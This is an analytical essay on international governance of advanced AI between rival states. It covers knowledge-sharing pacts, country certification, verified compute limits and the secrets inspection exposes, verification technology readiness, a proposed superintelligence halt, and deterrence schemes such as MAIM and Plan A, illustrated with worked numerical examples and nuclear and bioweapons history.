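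If governments agree on nothing, one may still gain a lasting lead and impose its own rules. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this outcome, hegemony, among the ways AI could be governed, and find it the most ethically troubling. The possibility of hegemony also weakens any agreement between rivals. States usually keep their promises because others can retaliate later, but a state that gained overwhelming power from a single violation would have no retaliation to fear.

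### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also share knowledge with a laggard in return for the laggard staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a deal between two states. Their research brings immediate benefits and may at some unknown point produce transformative AI, which gives the winner a lasting advantage. New technology sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under the deal, the laggard stops its own research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race.

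The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader no longer has to fear losing. Accidents become rarer because only the leader tests anything new. Whether both accept depends on the gap between them, as one of Stafford and Trager's examples shows. A state doing research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of producing transformative AI. Once that happens, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

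| Gap in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would share | Prefers to race | Race |
| 2 | Would share | Would stop | Pact |
| 3 or more | Refuses to share | Would stop | Race |

Stafford and Trager use the term "Goldilocks effect" for the idea that a deal in which the leader shares and the laggard gives up is possible only when the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and a leader three discoveries ahead has too little to fear from a race to share anything. The effect does not apply if the immediate benefits of research are small, because a laggard that is far behind then stops on its own or accepts a pact.

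The pact works only if the stakes are high. If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would stop whatever the gap, but the leader would never share, because it has less to lose in a race.

Paying the laggard not to race would often work less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader made a single payment, the laggard could take it and race anyway. If the leader paid in installments, its lead would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would race while it still had a chance. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that breaks its promise.

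The pact can survive even if one side cannot see what the other is doing. If the laggard can do research in secret, it still has to pay for the research, and an accident would expose it. Cheating may therefore not be worthwhile if accidents are frequent or transformative AI is far off. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can promise to share on a fixed schedule. This arrangement may collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has discovered nothing new looks the same as one that is holding back. Stafford and Trager test these cases separately, so their results do not show that a pact would hold if neither side could see the other.

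Both sides also know the size of the gap when the pact begins, whereas the United States and China do not know the size of theirs. In the example, an error of one discovery is enough to make one side refuse. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, so that at least nobody would have to count discoveries.

The laggard would have to let its rival reach transformative AI first and could do nothing afterwards, because the model ends at that point. A government that expected its rival to use transformative AI against it would demand more than old research. The leader may also have little to offer, since Chinese companies already get some American knowledge through published papers and distillation without promising anything in return.

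Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology, but many other countries objected to a permanent division between those that had the bomb and those that did not. The superpowers revised the draft from the second half of 1967, and the final version promised access to civilian nuclear technology. They most wanted to include the countries that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade, which fits the idea that a leader makes concessions only to a laggard it has reason to fear. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons today, and nine have them.

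The treaty is weaker evidence that sharing knowledge causes restraint. Countries also joined because a superpower promised to protect them, and nobody could make that promise to China or the United States. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of these also finds that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons program.

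A leader could share only its methods for making AI safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that this would signal a wish to avoid a race, and that other states would probably adopt a method that worked. The leader would not need to know the exact size of its lead or monitor the laggard's research. But it would get no promise of restraint in return, and a small improvement in safety can tempt states to deploy sooner.

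### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a regime that would require little information about rivals' capabilities. An international organization would certify countries, not companies or models, if their regulators enforced minimum safety standards. Member states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The proposal draws on the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering.

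Inspectors would check how well a country supervises its companies and leave the companies themselves to national regulators. A country with advanced laboratories would therefore reveal fewer secrets than if an agency inspected them directly. The organization could also require members to write the trade restrictions into their own laws. States usually have to act together to punish a violator, but punishment would then be automatic unless they acted together to prevent it.

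The threat depends on the size of the market that members control. A small country could hardly do without American, European and Chinese buyers, whereas the United States or China might decide that it could. Customs officials would also have to know which goods were made with AI from an uncertified country, which gets harder as more companies use AI to write software and design products. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that nuclear governance differs in another way, because the IAEA is backed by a non-proliferation treaty and the bodies on which Trager and colleagues base their plan are not.

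Certification covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues defend this limit by pointing out that private companies do most of the advanced development. They also expect military arms control to take longer. But the same company can supply both civilian and military customers, and a government could comply fully with the civilian rules while secretly racing to develop military AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues support such schemes for civilian risks but doubt that they could restrain a military race.

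### What each regime has to observe

Governments can combine these regimes. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts several overlapping institutions, none with authority over the others. It warns that this would leave gaps, and that a state unhappy with one institution could turn to another or create its own. Combining regimes helps only if they do not all depend on the same missing information. National standards and certification, for example, would both miss a secret military project.

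The table includes three regimes from the earlier list that depend heavily on inspection, warnings or threats.

| Regime | What someone must observe | What happens if they misjudge it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional norms | What colleagues publish and build | Dangerous work continues in secret or outside the profession |
| National standards | What companies do at home, and whether rivals adopt similar rules | The careful country slows down alone |
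| Non-proliferation with norms of use | Chips and other inputs that cross borders, and how members use AI | A new competitor appears, or a restricted laggard takes more risks |
| Verified limits | Whether a rival has exceeded the limit, early enough to respond | A cheater gains the lead, or a false alarm restarts the race |
| International monopoly | Whether anyone else has the means to compete, and who controls the monopoly | A secret competitor emerges, or one state captures the monopoly |
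| Knowledge-sharing pact | The size of the gap, and whether at least one side is keeping its promise | The leader stops sharing, or the laggard returns to the race |
| Certification of countries | How well regulators supervise civilian AI, and which goods were made with it | Unsafe products reach other markets, or a military race continues unnoticed |
| Incident channels | Accidents, and whether a warning is true | Governments ignore a real danger or prepare for a false one |
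| Deterrence | Which project has gone too far, and where it is | A state attacks a harmless project or fails to stop a dangerous one |

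## Verified limits and the secrets that inspection exposes

A state can prove it is keeping to an arms limit by letting its rival inspect its territory, but the inspectors may also learn where it is weak. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this risk is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

The more familiar explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could remove this fear by opening every site to inspectors at any time. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspection would expose a cheater at once, so cheating would gain it no more than arming openly without a deal, while keeping the deal would save both sides the cost of a race.

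### Too little inspection and too much

Inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency-security trade-off. If deterring cheating requires more inspection than is safe, no level of inspection is acceptable.

Suppose an arms race is worth 40 to each of two states and a deal is worth 50 to each. Cheating without getting caught is worth 80 to the inspected state, but getting caught restarts the race. If inspectors catch a cheater with probability p, cheating is worth 80 − 40p on average, so the inspected state complies only if p is at least 75 percent.

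Suppose also that better inspection exposes more secrets, so that a race is worth 40 + 12p to the inspecting state instead of 40. That state keeps the deal as long as p is no more than 83 percent, so any level of inspection between 75 and 83 percent works. If the secrets are worth 25p instead, the state breaks the deal once p passes 40 percent, and no level of inspection works. Dividing the 100 unequally would not help, because the smallest shares the two states would accept add up to 120 − 15p, which is always more than 100.

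States can avoid the trade-off if they can see enough from outside to check that rivals are complying. In the 1920s and 1930s, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily watch the work. They failed to limit armies and air forces, since a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have checked such factories, but Britain feared that the inspectors would also discover how few war supplies it had.

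The trade-off can also make an innocent state look guilty. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had hidden the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A government that refuses to open its AI laboratories might likewise be hiding a violation or only protecting other secrets.

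### Technologies with both civilian and military uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make the trade-off severe. They look at how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much inspection a deal needs, and at how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets an inspector might see.

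| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognize | Few obstacles to a deal (long-range missiles since 1970) | States watch from outside or restrict inspectors' access (warships, aircraft) |
| Military use hard to recognize | States accept intrusive inspection (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" (cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970) |

Nuclear technology shows why the number of uses matters. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors need to go inside. But they learn little there about the country's army or the rest of its industry, so many governments have let them in.

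Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies, which make 29 cases because some changed category over time. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biotechnology has an arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. They count the treaty as support for their theory because states cannot verify compliance with it. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, since both a missing treaty and a weak one count in its favor.

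### Missiles that satellites could count

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles on each side, with inspectors to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and the talks failed. In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced limits on missile launchers, and each side used its own satellites to check that the other complied.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it mainly to missiles becoming easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1962, American intelligence reported that Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos, while larger space rockets left from well-known launch centers. Satellites improved during the same years, and both changes made counting easier, so this case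 cannot show how much each contributed.

A comparison with anti-satellite weapons gives better evidence for Vaynman and Volpe's argument. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to limit these weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989, although they signed missile treaties in 1979 and 1987. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a complete ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could disclose information too sensitive to risk.

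SALT I also limited only what each side could see. It capped missile launchers but not warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to put more warheads on each missile.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did need inspectors, because these missiles were small and moved around on trucks. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept them on its own territory. Its negotiators later devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory that would show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. In terms of the example above, the sensor reduced the value of the exposed secrets from about 25p to about 12p.

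Better technology may not have been the only cause. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political change, such as a new leader, can lead states that expect deception to risk an agreement with intensive verification. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power two years before the treaty.

### The Soviet bioweapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and production of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, about 17 years after the treaty opened for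 signature.

The case fits the first half of the trade-off, since a ban that nobody could check did not restrain a state that wanted the weapons. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty required it to give up little more. But it could not easily prove that the weapons were gone. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet program, said that a tour of American sites in December 1991 convinced him that the United States had no biological weapons program.

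The second half of the trade-off appeared once the Soviet program was known. According to the arms control researchers Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, the United States then gave up a chance to secure routine inspections of Russian laboratories, mainly to protect its own biodefense work.

People rather than instruments provided the decisive evidence in this case, as they did in Iraq, where outsiders discovered most of the biological weapons program only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. States could not count on either event happening.

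### What inspectors could see of AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A military AI system may look the same as a civilian one to anyone who cannot examine its inner workings, and AI will be part of so many other systems that states will refuse such examinations. However, their study excludes technologies that serve only as components, such as microprocessors, so it does not test limits on the chips used to train AI, where most proposals for AI agreements begin.

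Inspectors could observe several things, and each would tell them something about a country's capability and something else that it might want to hide.

| What inspectors observe | What it shows about capability | What else it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | How large a training run the country could attempt | Computing power available to its armed forces |
| Data centers and their power use | Where large training runs could take place | Targets for an attack |
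| Large training runs | Whether a run is larger than the agreed limit | Training methods, data and code |
| Staff | What kind of research a company is doing | Unpublished ideas, and people whom a rival could recruit |
| Tests of finished models | What the models can do | Weaknesses in the models, or the models themselves if security is poor |

Inspection would also make information about capabilities less private. Tests of internal models could show two governments that they are almost level. This might calm them while the agreement lasted, but if it collapsed, they would be close rivals who knew each other's capabilities, which is the most dangerous position in a decisive race.

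Outsiders can already account for much of the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But the data centers it had identified housed only 15 percent of the chips. Governments might locate more, since Epoch AI was looking only for large, visible sites and governments could combine public sources with their own intelligence.

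Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into supervising the chips they know about, tracking new chips and finding existing undeclared chips. They consider the first two tasks feasible because inspectors can shut down a facility they control, and very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. If dangerous AI requires fewer chips, finding undeclared ones is the first task to become unmanageable, because a small facility looks much like any other building.

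Algorithmic progress reduces the number of chips required, and it is much harder to see. A better training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads and notes until someone uses it. A limit on chips alone could therefore repeat the experience of SALT I, with countries getting more from each chip instead of adding chips.

### A proposed halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the most detailed agreements of this kind. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continue to use existing AI. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that superintelligence built with today's methods could cause human extinction.

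The limits apply to the number of calculations used to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ calculations, training is banned.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²², developers need no approval.

The upper limit is low, since training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the limit permits. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. If such a model already existed, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would require more invasive checks.

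Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would need about two years to reach the upper limit. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Governments would also search for existing chips and track new ones from the factory. They could respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and in serious cases by disrupting the project.

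The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would need approval to train it. If research restrictions cut the yearly factor to 1.5, the same reduction would take about 11 years. A single discovery could shorten either period, as the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

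Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check compliance with the research ban. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), from the same institute, lists 28 possible verification mechanisms. But governments would be trying to observe what people think and discuss, and the Soviet and Iraqi cases suggest that such evidence can take years to appear.

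The proposal meets the transparency requirement by asking for extensive access, which makes the security requirement much harder to meet. It acknowledges that inspections could leak sensitive information and that governments could abuse their new powers over researchers. It also says that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and suggests starting with smaller measures to build confidence.

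The proposal may also be running out of time, because it aims to stop AI before it can automate AI research. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, Anthropic's models were already outperforming people on some AI research tasks by August 2026. If existing models can do enough of this research, limits on new training will not be sufficient, and inspectors will also have to check what those models are being used for.

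### How ready the checks are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips over several months. It calls them layers because each could eventually verify compliance by itself, with the others as backup.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of its work for confidential analysis | States may not trust the chip's supplier |
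| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined record the data passing between chips | Nobody has solved all the technical problems of analyzing the data |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | The analysis probably needs a separate set of trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Everyone involved may stay loyal |
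| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and surveillance | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that depend on people need relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain. Baker and colleagues judge that the technical layers will not be reliable against a determined state until researchers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that, of 20 mechanisms built into or around chips, those most important for a treaty are still in research and development, including on-chip meters and proof of how a developer trained a model.

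In an August 2026 assessment, IFP estimated that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification and found that most of the promising technologies are not yet working prototypes. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to conduct large-scale inspections or shut down data centers.

IFP recommends that government and industry build test facilities, hold contests in which teams try to defeat one another's systems, and then construct a data center whose work outsiders can verify. It expects a complete prototype to require a series of pilot projects. This would probably take years rather than months, although a crisis could bring more money and people. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028. If they are right, the technology for a narrow agreement may arrive after governments most need it.

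Better tools would also make an agreement last longer. In Gan's example of a pause between unequal rivals, halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement sustainable until month 31.8.

Some of the proposed tools would work like the sensor at the missile factory. One would let an AI system examine a company's secrets, report only whether the company has broken the agreement, and then erase its own memory. Both governments would have to trust the system, which may be difficult. Coe and Vaynman note that a neutral inspector could in principle eliminate the trade-off, but that American intelligence reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

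### Whether AI can be counted and capped

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general capability. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack, and an inspector would find the same equipment in both cases. They also expect China to cheat while American courts make American companies comply. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that makes the counting argument, which is no reason to accept or reject it.

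Their example is a good objection to a ban on military uses of AI, but a weaker one to a limit on training. Inspectors who check the size of a training run do not need to know what the finished model will do. They can also count at least some of the equipment, since advanced chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty as perhaps the closest precedent, because it combined detailed technical limits with elaborate verification.

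This solution also restricts civilian AI. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option from the period between the world wars. The great powers could have made limits on mechanized armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have lost the benefits of cars and trucks. A ban on all large training runs also makes violations easier to recognize, but governments would accept the loss of civilian benefits only if they considered advanced AI far more dangerous than tanks.

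Counting also works less well for chips than for missiles. A missile in a silo poses about the same threat from year to year unless someone modifies it, but better algorithms can make the same chip several times as useful. A ceiling on chips or training would therefore have to fall regularly, and each reduction would bring more facilities and people under inspection.

Dodge and Hochberg instead want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise. This would not require China's consent or reveal American secrets to Chinese inspectors. But it depends on tracking many of the same chips, and they describe current enforcement as leaky. They mention three men Singapore charged with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted chips. Smuggling on that scale may be tolerable if the policy aims only to slow China down. It would be more serious under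 an agreement in which both sides had stopped, because a hidden stock of chips could then decide who got ahead.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could limit what they do with AI instead of what they build. A promise not to use AI against another country's power grid, for instance, would not require anyone to open a data center to inspectors. But the victim could respond only after an attack, and the promise would not prevent a disaster that began during training or testing.

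## Deterring a rival whose projects are hard to see

A state that cannot inspect its rival's data centers can still threaten to disable them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to make such threats because none would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate the others. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each state refrains from seeking dominance because it expects its rivals to disable its project before the attempt succeeds.

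The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, in which each side threatened to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has finished anything. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The threat deters only if a rival can do four things:

- see the project;
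- recognize when it becomes dangerous, with enough time left to act;
- disable or seriously delay it;
- keep its response limited, so that it does not start a war.

### Whether a rival can see the project

Large AI projects are hard to hide because they need so many chips. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computing power used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and the data centers that supply it are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Analysts can also use satellite images to check what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found that commercial announcements did not always match the activity at the sites.

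But an image of a data center does not show whether its chips are serving customers or training an internal model. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, raises this objection among others. It also argues that chips and buildings are unreliable measures of progress because a better algorithm can move a country ahead without more of either. The United States had been following Chinese AI for years when DeepSeek released R1, yet senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

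The two sides also don't see each other equally well. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese spies will probably have the easier task, because security at American laboratories is lax and Chinese companies work closely with their government. The United States can at least study the models that Chinese companies release openly. A spy who checks on a rival's progress may also steal its methods, so the rival has reason to treat any spying as an attempt to overtake it.

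Deterrence makes projects harder to see, because a state that fears an attack may split its project among several sites or spread false reports that the project is going badly.

### Recognizing the dangerous moment

Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states treat an "intelligence recursion" as a line that a rival must not cross. The term refers to fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. They consider it the most plausible way for a state to turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

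An outsider would struggle to tell when a company had crossed this line. AI already does some AI research, and the company could hand over the rest gradually, using the same chips and buildings. Even its own managers might disagree about when the research had become fully autonomous.

David Abecassis objects that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time at months to years. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly a rival can detect the recursion. Suppose detection takes three months on average, with the same chance of success each day. The chance of detecting a recursion before it produced superintelligence would be nearly 100 percent if it took two years, 86 percent if it took six months and 14 percent if it took two weeks. If a government also needed two months to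 decide and act, its chance of stopping the six-month recursion would be at most 74 percent.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that a line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison supports their point less than it seems to, because everyone would notice if the grid failed. AI research is harder to see, so a vague line would leave a government unsure what its rival had done and whether it was forbidden.

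### False alarms and missed projects

A government that misses a dangerous project does nothing while its rival gains the power to dominate it. If it mistakes a harmless project for a dangerous one, it attacks needlessly. AI Frontiers gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, which American officials might mistake for an attempt to build superintelligence.

Even fairly accurate monitoring can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a rival has a dangerous project 5 percent of the time. Monitoring raises an alarm in 80 percent of those cases, but also in 10 percent of the cases where there is no such project. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

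| | Dangerous project | No dangerous project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 percent, are real. Harmless cases are so much more common than dangerous projects that a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

A government might still attack after every alarm. If the attacks always worked, they would prevent domination in 40 cases and be needless in 95, so attacking would seem worthwhile to any government that considered domination more than 2.4 times as bad as a needless attack. A government that considered domination more than 86 times as bad would attack even without an alarm. Governments will therefore demand less evidence before attacking when they believe the stakes are higher.

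The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| Original example | 30% |
| Monitoring catches every dangerous project | 34% |
| False alarms fall from 10 to 1 percent of harmless cases | 81% |
| Dangerous projects exist 1 percent of the time instead of 5 | 7% |

More spying aimed only at detecting every project would therefore do little to prevent needless attacks. Evidence that a project is harmless would help governments far more, and the rival is best placed to supply it.

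The last row shows a difficulty for deterrence. If the threat works and rivals abandon most of their dangerous projects, nearly all the remaining alarms are false. But a government that stopped responding to alarms would no longer deter anyone.

### When states attack on weak evidence

Political scientists have studied the same problem with nuclear weapons. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that may be building a bomb and an adversary that receives only noisy signals of its progress. While the bomb seems far off, the adversary has reason to wait, since the program may fail without an attack. The adversary becomes willing to fight once it believes the bomb is close. Because the signals are noisy, it may attack a program that was years from success, or wait until the other state already has the bomb.

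The period in which an attack seems neither too early nor too late could be shorter for an AI project than for a nuclear program. A nuclear program has to produce enough fissile material for a weapon, which takes time even after scientists know how to make it. If AI sped up AI research, the last stage of development could be the fastest, so a government that waited for clear signals might get them too late to act.

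Debs and Monteiro, whose work on secret arming explains why states may attack without conclusive proof, also find that preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming when such wars are more effective. An effective attack deters real projects, as in the last row of the table, but it also makes states more willing to act on a doubtful alarm. Better means of disabling AI projects could therefore lead to fewer dangerous projects but more mistaken attacks.

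They illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles of banned weapons when they left the following March. This did not reassure American officials, who believed that Iraq was good at hiding them. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had argued in September 2002 against waiting for certainty, saying "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". American searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion either.

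More reports did not correct the error, because many were not independent. The presidential commission that investigated the failure reported in 2005 that virtually all the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, who had made it up. In the example above, a second alarm would raise the chance of a dangerous project from 30 to 77 percent if its errors were independent of the first alarm's, but would leave it at 30 percent if both alarms came from the same informant.

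It is hard to know how much uncertainty contributed to the Iraq War. Removing Saddam Hussein had been official American policy since 1998, so some officials might have wanted to invade even with better intelligence. The United States also expected an easy victory over a much weaker country. An attack on China would be far more dangerous, so an American president would presumably demand stronger evidence. That would make needless attacks rarer and missed projects more common. This restraint applies least to covert sabotage, which seems to require few resources and be easy to deny. A government might therefore use it on evidence too weak to justify open force.

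### Disabling a project without starting a war

Hendrycks and Khoja are confident that states could disrupt an advanced AI project, because it depends on expensive hardware, large sites and fragile supply chains. Protecting all of these would take enough time and effort to make the developer less competitive. *Against racing to AGI* supports deterrence as an alternative to racing but considers it implausible that deterrence could permanently halt progress. A country that loses a data center still has its researchers and their knowledge.

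Critics at the research organization RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, doubt that the threat would deter even if states could carry it out. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or gets caught pursuing it, so it may as well try. Suppose a project costs 1 and success is worth 10. If rivals stop it 80 percent of the time, trying is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1, or 1, and the state goes ahead. Trying would have a negative expected value only if rivals stopped the project more than 90 percent of the time.

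A harsher response would deter more easily. If getting caught also meant a loss of 5, for instance because the state lost data centers its economy relied on, trying would be worth 1 − 0.8 × 5, or −3. But such a response is more likely to provoke retaliation, and after a false alarm it would inflict the same loss on an innocent state.

Hendrycks and colleagues try to manage this with an escalation ladder, in which states begin with mild interference and take stronger measures only if the rival carries on. They also recommend building data centers away from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja add that early steps can serve as a warning, and that even a state bent on dominance would have to divert money from research to protection.

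They also argue that MAIM works whether or not the victim knows who sabotaged it. This is true if the aim is only to delay the project, but sabotage meant as a warning works only if the victim knows who did it. A victim that cannot tell who interfered, or mistakes an ordinary breakdown for interference, may retaliate against the wrong country or learn nothing.

*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. But companies need good security to keep criminals from stealing their models, and a rival may not be able to tell whether that security is meant to stop thieves or to block sabotage.

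If each government thinks that appearing close to superintelligence will prompt the other to strike, each has a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger, like poor visibility, comes from the race and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They are right that frightened governments would consider sabotage anyway, but they also expect international norms to become more accepting of it, which would make it easier for a government to act on a false alarm.

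### A threat that backs an agreement

States can practice a crude form of MAIM without any agreement, using their own spies and means of attack. This might deter a huge project that took years and left obvious traces. To make deterrence reliable, they would need the rival's cooperation to clear harmless projects and agree on what counts as dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, writing that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification. They hope the standoff will last for some years while states build verification systems.

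*AI 2040*, a July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, starts with an agreement and adds a threat to enforce it. In its scenario, called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The proposal presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a forecast. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit research group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

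*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the United States and China would move nearly all their AI chips into data centers that each could audit. They would then raise a shared limit on capabilities. If one country broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's computing power, but would expect to lose its own in return. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. In the version that Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes, the United States puts almost all its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips keep running only while China sends them permission.

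Deliberate vulnerability would address two weaknesses of MAIM. Neither side would have to wonder whether its threat would work, and auditors could look for undeclared chips or tampering, which are easier to recognize than dangerous research. If these audits cut false alarms to 1 percent of harmless cases, four in five alarms would be real. Deliberate vulnerability could also make up for slow detection. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a firm that discovers a breach can only start racing too, which does not undo the cheater's lead. Destroying the cheater's chips could undo it, if the breach were discovered before the lead was decisive.

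The threat also addresses a danger that the agreement would create. Both countries would keep adding chips while the deal held back AI research, and if the deal collapsed, they could use this stock to advance extremely quickly. Forethought calls the stock "dry tinder" and points out that it could make the world less safe than having no deal, if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented this. Destroying the chips as the deal broke down would prevent the rapid advance, so the plan depends on both governments being willing to do it.

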